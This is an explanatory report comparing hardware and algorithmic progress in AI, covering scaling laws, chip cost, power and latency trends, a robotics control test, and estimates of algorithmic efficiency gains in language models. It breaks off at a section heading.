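# Comparing hardware and algorithmic progress in AI perception, control and reasoning

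## What is measured, and for which tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because chip makers sell processors that do more arithmetic for the money, developers buy more of those processors each year, and researchers find methods and data that get better results from the same amount of arithmetic. Researchers who study AI progress try to measure the rate of each and separate their effects. An early paper, *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015), outlined the questions of how hardware and algorithms interact, how sub-fields such as perception and language relate, and what this implies for the jobs that machines could take over. Much of the measurement since then comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and those numbers may not hold for a machine that has to see a road or move an arm.

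### Perception, control and reasoning

Perception means turning raw signals into a description of what is there, such as labelling the cyclist in a photograph of a street or turning speech into text. Control means choosing movements for a body or a vehicle, moment by moment, to reach a goal, such as holding a car in its lane through a bend. Reasoning means working from information to a conclusion, such as finding the bug in a page of code, and includes tasks in language, mathematics and software.

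A self-driving car needs perception, reasoning and control. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the parts of the system built by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A sensor fusion encoder handles perception by combining camera images, radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser) into a list of the objects around the car. A vision-language model, a neural network that handles pictures and text together, helps with situations that require reasoning. If a vehicle is burning up ahead, for example, the car should turn round even though the lanes may be physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and to produce a path for the car, which is the control task.

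The parts also run at different speeds. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models help with scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but they are "too slow for real-time control" and have too little spatial awareness on their own. Driving requires faster responses than a chatbot, whose user can wait a minute for a better answer. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that milliseconds matter when an object appears from behind a parked car.

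Some self-driving cars have a pure end-to-end design, in which one network turns raw pixels into steering commands and no separate part handles perception. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. For measurement, perception, control and reasoning are best treated as kinds of task rather than kinds of machine. A tester can still score how an end-to-end car drives, but if the car clips a traffic cone, the tester can't tell whether it missed the cone or steered badly.

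### Training compute and inference compute

The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10^15) FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. People write both as "FLOPS", so they are easy to confuse.

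Training compute is the total number of operations used to build a model. The figures in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* include both pre-training, the long first stage on a very large dataset, and the fine-tuning that adapts the model afterwards. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for estimating both. Running a model with N parameters (adjustable values) takes about 2N operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about 6N per token, because after each prediction the computer must also work out how to correct every parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction itself.

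Training a small model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A machine running at one petaFLOP per second would finish in about a day and a half. Generating a thousand-token answer with the trained model takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, sixty million times less. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest training runs above 10^26 FLOP, an amount that would take the same machine about 3,200 years.

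Developers can trade training compute against inference compute. Bengio and colleagues describe "reasoning systems" that write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more inference compute and has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. A self-driving car has less scope for extra inference compute, because the model has to run on the car's hardware and finish in time. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run on a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them and drive the car. The training takes place in a data centre, so the compute used for it can grow with the company's spending.

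Running a model also depends on memory and the links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. *Our latest work*, a listing from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What a scaling law is

More training compute makes models better, often along a curve, called a scaling law, that researchers can fit in advance. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, the loss on that token is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

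With model size and data chosen well for each budget, they found that

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. This is a power law: multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Ten times the compute leaves 89% of the loss. If a model starts at a loss of 3.0, it goes to 2.67 with ten times the compute, to 2.38 with a hundred times and to 2.12 with a thousand. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a millionfold. That sounds like a miserable return, but loss is a compressed scale. Going from 3.0 to 1.5 raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 5% to about 22%, and small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model is good for.

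The curve cannot fall for ever. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but noted that one must come before the loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers at Waymo may have seen a bend in driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on about 450,000 hours of driving. The models take in the positions and speeds of the things around the car, already extracted from the sensors, and predict where each will go next, the car included. Loss again fell as a power law, but the fit was much better with a constant added:

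L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used. That remaining loss might come from the real unpredictability of traffic, the limited dataset, or detail that the perception system drops before passing its output to the forecasting model. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes. For the same amount of training compute, the best size for a driving model was about one-fiftieth of the best size for a language model.

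Researchers do not yet agree on why power laws appear. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) ties the curve to two statistical properties of human language, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws from data without any such structure built in. Until researchers settle this, the steepness of the curve for text is a poor substitute for measuring it on a robot arm.

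A scaling law relates performance to compute, so using it to describe progress over time also requires knowing how fast compute is growing and how fast better methods are shifting the curve.

### Four inputs, and the trouble with "hardware"

Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress. Compute grows through both better chips and more spending, so there are four inputs to keep apart. For the most compute-hungry models, they put annual growth at about 5 times in training compute, 2 to 6 times in algorithmic efficiency and 2.5 times in dataset size. Multiplying all three would count some of the growth twice, because training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so some of the extra compute is used to train on the bigger dataset. Better data, however, improves the model at the same compute. Most estimates include that gain in "algorithmic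 progress", which is why Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the label a bit of a misnomer.

Most of the rise in computing power comes from higher spending, though in ordinary speech "hardware progress" tends to mean the whole rise. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that each year training compute for leading language models grows by a factor of 5, training cost by 3.5, and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute, although the match is partly luck because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. On these figures, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute, counted in doublings.

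A separate Epoch AI analysis splits the growth in training compute into chip speed, number of chips and length of training runs. Compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, while the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. (The three multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.2 because different models are missing different data.) Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth.

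A claim that one chip is better than another should state what performance is measured against, such as price or power use. A buyer with a fixed budget looks at operations per dollar. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The designer of a battery-powered robot may care more about operations per watt.

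The distinction between better chips and higher spending matters when comparing kinds of task. A company that doubles its data centre doubles the computing power it can use for training, but adds none to the computer inside a car or a robot. Better chips and more efficient algorithms help both in the data centre and on board.

### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some researchers report a growth factor per year and others a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times in a year, so the yearly factor is

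g = 2^(12/T)

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.83 | about 33,000 |
| 9 months | 1.33 | 2.52 | about 10,000 |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.68 | 181 |
| 20 months | 0.6 | 1.52 | 64 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.41 | 32 |

The last column shows that a one-month error in the doubling time, between 8 and 9 months, changes the ten-year total by a factor of three. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 5 times a year gives a doubling time of 5.2 months.

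When two inputs grow together, their yearly factors multiply. Suppose chips double in performance per dollar every 24 months and better algorithms halve the compute a task needs every 8 months. At constant spending, the combined factor is 1.41 × 2.83, or 4 times a year. Adding doublings is easier, since 0.5 plus 1.5 makes 2 a year, or one every 6 months. Doubling times can't be added this way, and averaging 24 and 8 months gives 16, which is far too long.

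Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress by multiplying physical compute by the factor that better methods save. This assumes that a new method saves the same factor at every scale, but Ho points out that some methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones. The split between hardware and algorithms is also partly an accounting convention, because each affects the other. Brundage noted that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for algorithms, and that some software advances make larger clusters of chips usable.

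### Do the rates differ, and would that date automation?

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that progress on digital tasks had proved difficult to translate into robotics. Perception or control might be improving more slowly than reasoning, or they might be improving just as fast but have started from a lower level or need to reach a higher one. Only measuring the rate of improvement can distinguish these possibilities, because they look the same at any single moment. Brundage similarly criticized economists of the time for basing their theories on the state of the art at one moment, without addressing how it would change. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, for instance, had listed perception and manipulation among the bottlenecks to automation, while others chose creativity or social skill.

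Predicting when a system will be able to do a task requires knowing both how fast effective compute for the task is growing and how much more the task needs. If effective compute grows fourfold each year and the task needs 1,000 times more than it has now, getting there takes about five years. Another task, whose effective compute only doubles each year but which needs just 8 times more, gets there in three. For physical work, the amount needed depends on how rare failures must be. Brundage observed that a system can beat people in almost every case and still be unsellable because of how it fails in the rest. Jobs also combine several tasks. If one system handles language well and another handles perception well, a customer-service job that requires both still needs a person until someone gets the two to work in a single machine.

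## How fast processing hardware improves

People often mix up four measures of how fast hardware improves. Operations per dollar is how much arithmetic a buyer gets for the money. Operations per watt is how much arithmetic a chip does with a given amount of power. Latency is the delay between asking a model for an answer and getting it. Total compute bought is the combined speed of all the chips that customers buy, and it grows fastest because budgets grow while chips improve.

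### Operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. It combined estimates of each chip type's quarterly sales, inflation-adjusted price and performance. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

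Three years is a short period for fitting a trend with jumps like that, but longer comparisons give about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or 1.49 times a year over nine years. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the rate at about 1.5 times a year over six decades.

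The measured rate of improvement also depends on the number format. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits of accuracy, or in 16, 8 or 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so chip makers have kept adding faster, coarser formats. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025) summarises an older Epoch AI study in which 16-bit operations on specialised matrix circuits ran about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones. If a graph switches formats partway along, the speedup from the switch looks like an improvement in the chips themselves.

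One remedy is to compare all chips in the same number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares every chip at 32 bits, which is consistent but ignores the formats that developers now use most. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, uses 16 bits and finds that chip speed, ignoring price, grew 36% a year and that new formats added further gains. Epoch AI's price series instead multiplies each operation by its number of bits, so two 4-bit operations count the same as one 8-bit operation.

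Prices can also distort measures of hardware progress. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at a selling price that includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia cut its margin, operations per dollar would rise even though the hardware had not improved.

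### Operations per watt

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*), which means it doubles about every two years. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion.

Data-centre records give a rough check on that rate. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest site's power capacity has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Compute therefore doubles 1.71 times a year and power 1.2 times, so compute per watt grows by 0.51 doublings a year, or a factor of 1.43.

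The owner of a data centre can compensate for slow efficiency gains by connecting more power. A walking robot's computer and motors share one battery, and its body has to shed the computer's heat. If the designer can't raise the power limit, a 40% annual gain in efficiency takes almost seven years to provide ten times as much computation.

### Latency

Latency behaves differently from the other measures because a chip spends much of its time moving data rather than calculating. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each and spread over 20 H100 chips. Producing one token takes 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can finish in 0.05 milliseconds. But they also have to read all 1.6 terabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 27 milliseconds at their combined bandwidth of 60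 terabytes per second. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle 99.8% of the time, and doubling their speed would save about 0.03 milliseconds per token.

Operators fill the idle time by serving many users at once, since the chips can read the parameters once and use them for everybody's next token. This raises throughput, the total number of tokens per second, but nobody gets an answer sooner. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, both published by the benchmarking body MLCommons:

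| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token (90% of requests are faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |

The busy setting produces 61 times as many tokens in total, but each user gets them at a fifth of the speed. A vendor could advertise either result. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off by calculating the fastest generation speed available at each cost per token, given the limits on arithmetic, memory and the network between chips.

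This trade-off helps explain some startling claims about new hardware. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for the GB300 system one generation earlier, on a coding workload where every user gets 160 tokens per second. The older system can probably serve very few users at that speed, so a moderately faster system looks enormously better even though its arithmetic isn't 30 times more efficient. Nexithon Technologies also reports an Epoch AI estimate that a GB300 can do about 25 times as much work as an H100 when running AI agents, with only 2.5 times the 8-bit operations per second. Part of that gain comes from linking 72 chips together instead of eight, which nearly doubles the capacity of each chip with the same silicon.

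Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data, is a better guide to latency than operations per second. In the older Epoch AI study that Adrian summarises, bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and computing speed every 2.3. Bandwidth has grown faster lately. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, puts the gain from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chip at 11-fold for bandwidth and at least 56-fold for low-precision arithmetic. Those chips are about six years apart, so bandwidth grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year and arithmetic speed by a factor of roughly 2, partly because the arithmetic used shorter number formats. Based on the bandwidth figures in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, replacing the 20 H100s in the worked example with 20 of Nvidia's newer B200s would cut the time from 27 milliseconds to about 11.

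The delay before the first piece of data arrives from memory "has not improved at all" from one generation to the next, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Software can still remove much of the waiting. SemiAnalysis describes a program called TileRT that runs calculation, memory reads and communication at the same time. It reached up to 500 tokens per second for a single user on one B200 server, about three times the previous speed. Latency therefore has no steady yearly rate comparable to the 1.5 for price and the 1.4 for power, because it depends on the model, the software and how many users the operator puts on each machine.

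### Total compute bought

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures all available chips, not just new sales, and finds growth by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

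Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade. Multiplying this by 1.5 to account for cheaper compute gives 3.75, close to the factor of about 4 a year that they report for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's figure of 5 times a year covers language models since 2020, a shorter and busier period.

Spending on chips has grown less evenly than those averages suggest. Based on totals of Epoch AI's sales estimates, quarterly spending quadrupled from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the last, then grew 2.5-fold to $38.5 billion by the end of 2024 and 1.6-fold to $60.1 billion by the end of 2025. The leading AI developers have sustained faster growth. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year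 at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Chip designs will probably keep improving, but budgets could stop growing. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow to spend more, but their borrowing can't keep multiplying every year. Training runs have also grown faster than chip sales, partly because developers let them run for longer. A developer that wants to release a new model every few months can't keep extending them.

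### The same chips in a data centre and in a robot

The time hardware takes to improve tenfold depends on the measure used. The table shows the time for each measure if the current rate holds.

| What grows | Yearly factor | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5 | 1.4 |
| Compute sold each quarter | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49 | 5.8 |
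| Operations per watt | 1.4 | 6.8 |

Anyone who trains a model in a data centre can use the fastest of these rates, but a robot has to run its finished model within its own power limit. Chips from the same factory can therefore support growth of 5 times a year in training and 1.4 times a year on board the robot. Sending the robot's camera images to a data centre avoids the power limit, but this adds a network delay and makes the robot depend on its connection.

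Nvidia's Jetson AGX modules, small computers for robots and other machines, show how much advertised rates of improvement can differ from the rate at fixed power. The advertised speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications for three generations. The last column converts them to 8-bit operations per watt and excludes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the advertised speed by skipping multiplications by zero. Sparsity helps only if the developer has first set half of the model's parameters to zero.

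| Module | Year | Advertised operations per second | Basis of the figure | Maximum power | 8-bit operations per second per watt, without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Xavier | 2018 | 32 trillion | 8-bit | 30 W | 1.1 trillion |
| AGX Orin | 2022 | 275 trillion | 8-bit, with sparsity | 60 W | 2.3 trillion |
| AGX Thor | 2025 | 2,070 trillion | 4-bit, with sparsity | 130 W | 4.0 trillion |

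The advertised speed rose 65-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.8 a year. The switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2, sparsity for another 2, and the higher power limit for 4.3. The remaining improvement is a factor of 3.7, or about 1.2 a year. A developer whose model still works well at 4 bits benefits from the shorter format, but the format can't be shortened many more times because only four bits remain.

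Memory bandwidth on these modules rose even more slowly, doubling from 137 to 273 gigabytes per second in seven years. On Thor, reading all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model once takes at least 26 milliseconds in 8-bit format, or 13 milliseconds in 4-bit format.

### Eighty-three decisions a second

A test at the AI developer Anthropic shows how easily these rates produce a wrong forecast. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models to several robots, including a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot whose joints the models could drive directly. They estimate that driving the joints in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, because small errors topple a legged robot unless they are corrected at once. Without extended reasoning, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second. The researchers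 paused the simulation while waiting for each decision to study the models' skill separately from their speed.

Dividing 83 by 0.4 and by 0.2 gives a 208- to 415-fold gap, or 7.7 to 8.7 doublings. If speed doubled every two years, as operations per watt have done, closing the gap would take 15 to 17 years, so direct control of a legged robot would become possible in the early 2040s.

The 17-year calculation is correct, but it uses a two-year doubling in throughput, and the robot needs low latency. If memory limits a model's speed, faster arithmetic will barely help, so relying on better chips alone could take even longer than 17 years. But much of the present delay may come from running the models on shared commercial services. The wait varied with the provider and the load, and adding one or two images typically raised it from 2–8 seconds to 5–15 seconds. A dedicated server could remove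 some of that delay without new chips.

Even a very fast server would struggle to control a robot by writing out every joint force as text. At 83 decisions a second, each decision has to arrive within 12 milliseconds. A server that generates 500 tokens per second produces only six tokens in that time, and the four-legged robot has twelve joints. Engineers have at least three ways to avoid writing out the forces this way.

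They can use a much smaller model. Berman and colleagues also let the language models design and train small control networks of up to 200,000 parameters. A network of the maximum size needs about 400,000 operations per decision, or 33 million a second at the required rate. The H100 does about 40,000 times as many operations per second for each watt it uses. The hard part is training a small network to control the robot well, and running the network on faster chips doesn't make that easier.

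They can also divide the work between layers. In one set-up, the language model takes a camera image and sends a walking speed and direction to a pretrained controller, which works out the joint movements at the fast rate. In another, the model writes a short program that reads the robot's sensors and moves its joints without waiting for the model. Both did much better than direct control. The robot no longer falls over while it waits for the language model, but the model's delay still limits how soon the robot can change its plan.

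The remaining option is to send several movements at once. If each answer contains k movements, the model needs to answer only 83/k times a second. At 0.4 answers a second, k would have to be 208, which covers two and a half seconds of walking. A robot that slips during that time would keep following a plan made before the slip. A model that answers in a fifth of a second needs only about 17 movements per answer and can react five times a second, which may be enough if a simpler controller handles balance.

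Some robots don't need the high rate. An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, and Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulation for their arm. A slow model slows such an arm down, which costs its owner money, but the arm still works.

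## What counts as algorithmic progress

Better methods let a developer get the same result with less computation. Researchers measure this saving as the extra compute an older method would have needed to do as well, which lets them compare it with the yearly gains in chips.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this measure the compute-equivalent gain. They took a model trained with compute C, added an improvement, and estimated the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the unimproved model would need five times the compute.

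A single number can describe the gain from an algorithmic improvement only if the improvement reduces compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with compute C. For example, if the old method used 10^20 FLOP and the new one gets the same result with 2 × 10^19, then f(10^20) is 5.

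Scaling laws show how f changes with compute. Suppose the old method's error is k₁C^(−a₁) and the new method's error is k₂C^(−a₂), leaving out any error that no model can remove. The two match when

k₂ (C/f)^(−a₂) = k₁ C^(−a₁)

Dividing by k₂ and raising both sides to the power −1/a₂ gives C/f = (k₁/k₂)^(−1/a₂) · C^(a₁/a₂), so

f(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the slopes a₁ and a₂ are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain can still be large. With both slopes at 0.05, a method that cuts the error by 10% has a gain of (1/0.9)^20, or 8.2.

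If the new method has a steeper slope, the gain grows with compute. If a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 0.0625, then 1 − a₁/a₂ is 0.2, and each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or 1.58. Seven such rises multiply it by 25. A researcher who tests the method at the scale where the two curves cross sees no benefit.

The direction of the comparison also matters when the slopes differ. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho notes that people often conflate the extra compute that an old algorithm needs to match a new one with the compute that a new algorithm saves when it matches an old one. Davidson and colleagues' ratio C′/C measures the extra compute, and f(C) measures the saving. In the example, C′/C grows as C^(a₂/a₁ − 1), or C^0.25.

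| Compute, as a multiple of the crossing point | Saving when the new method matches the old, f(C) | Extra compute for the old method to match the new, C′/C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 million | 25 | 56 |

Multiplying physical compute C by the ratio C′/C gives an effective compute of C′, the amount the old method would have needed. If the slopes are equal, using ten times as many chips multiplies effective compute by 10. In the example, it multiplies effective compute by 17.8. Attributing a factor of 10 to hardware would then leave a factor of 1.78 attributed to algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything in the meantime.

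The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a language model to follow instructions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, improved instruction-following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold. The equivalent increase was more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, but many showed no gain. These figures count only training compute, and the compute needed to run the model is listed separately. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitting the best-rated one was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce. A robot that has 12 milliseconds for each decision couldn't use that method.

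### Where the gains in language models came from

An earlier statistical estimate put the efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by experiment, starting from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and ending with a modern version of the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, while the Transformer, a 2017 design, compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly.

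They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped individual components for alternatives, mostly older ones, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. A newer activation function (the formula that sets each unit's output) reduced that compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The factor was 1.67 for replacing an older optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), 1.87 for rescaling the network's internal values at an earlier point, and 1.09 for simplifying that rescaling. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

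Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the LSTM, gives a predicted gain of 21.7, but the modern Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the predicted combined gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works worse in a modern network than in the network it came from, and that replacing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates the value of each.

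Next they trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The fitted slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these slopes, the formula implies that the gain grows as compute to the power of 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. In the fitted curves, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. A Transformer with 2017-style parts had a slope of 0.089, so the later improvements had barely changed how it scaled.

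Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. The newer rule has a gain of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula. These figures are calculations rather than historical measurements, because nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

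At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, the gains multiply to a factor of about 3,360. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 (8.5 doublings), the Chinchilla rule 3.7 (1.9 doublings) and everything else 2.6 (1.4 doublings). The first two, which depend on scale, therefore account for 88% of the doublings. Better data or untested inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

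Gundlach and colleagues estimate much less algorithmic progress for small models, perhaps only about 20-fold over the whole period at 10^16 FLOP. Hardware that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in a decade, and at Epoch AI's recent rate for operations per dollar, 1.49 times a year, it improves 54-fold. For small language models, chips may therefore have improved more than algorithms. But the 20-fold figure leaves out better data and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Using rough estimates from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues put the small-scale total with both included at about 76-fold, which would mean that algorithms improved more than chips here too.

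### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models and reached their conclusion by extending the fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho, discussing an earlier version of the paper for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating" and pointed out that scale dependence might change with scale.

The total depends heavily on the slopes. In the paper's own checks, changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so their importance is better supported than the figure of 3,360. But that conclusion also assumes that the LSTM was tested fairly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published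 little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

The estimated gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a 2017-style Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. But that Transformer design would need only about 1/230 of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The reported gains of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, close to the larger figure.

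Some of the gains that the study treats as constant may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assign a fixed factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, cites two studies, which estimate a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

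### Progress against which baseline?

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress varies with the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute, inventing nothing new after the first year. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

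A forecaster who uses the 63% is therefore assuming that compute will keep growing. Forethought calculates the size of this effect from the paper's earlier, somewhat higher estimates. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured along the historical rise in compute, but about every 13 months when measured at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from a single change, the switch to Transformers, so even the 13-month figure is a poor guide to how fast a steady flow of smaller inventions would raise efficiency.

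Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what an extreme version of this dependence would look like. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until algorithm quality, A, reaches the amount of compute, T. Suppose T is 10 and A is 1,000, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 10 × 10, or 100. Raising A to a million does not change capability, but doubling T to 20 raises it to 400. An analyst who assumed the usual model would calculate A as capability divided by compute, get 10 before the doubling and 20 after, and report that algorithms had become twice as good, although A had not changed.

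Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that algorithms must work this way. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their runs kept getting larger, which gave them little reason to look for methods that got more out of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to that problem and make faster progress on it, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because they examine methods developed while compute was growing.

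### Does better data count?

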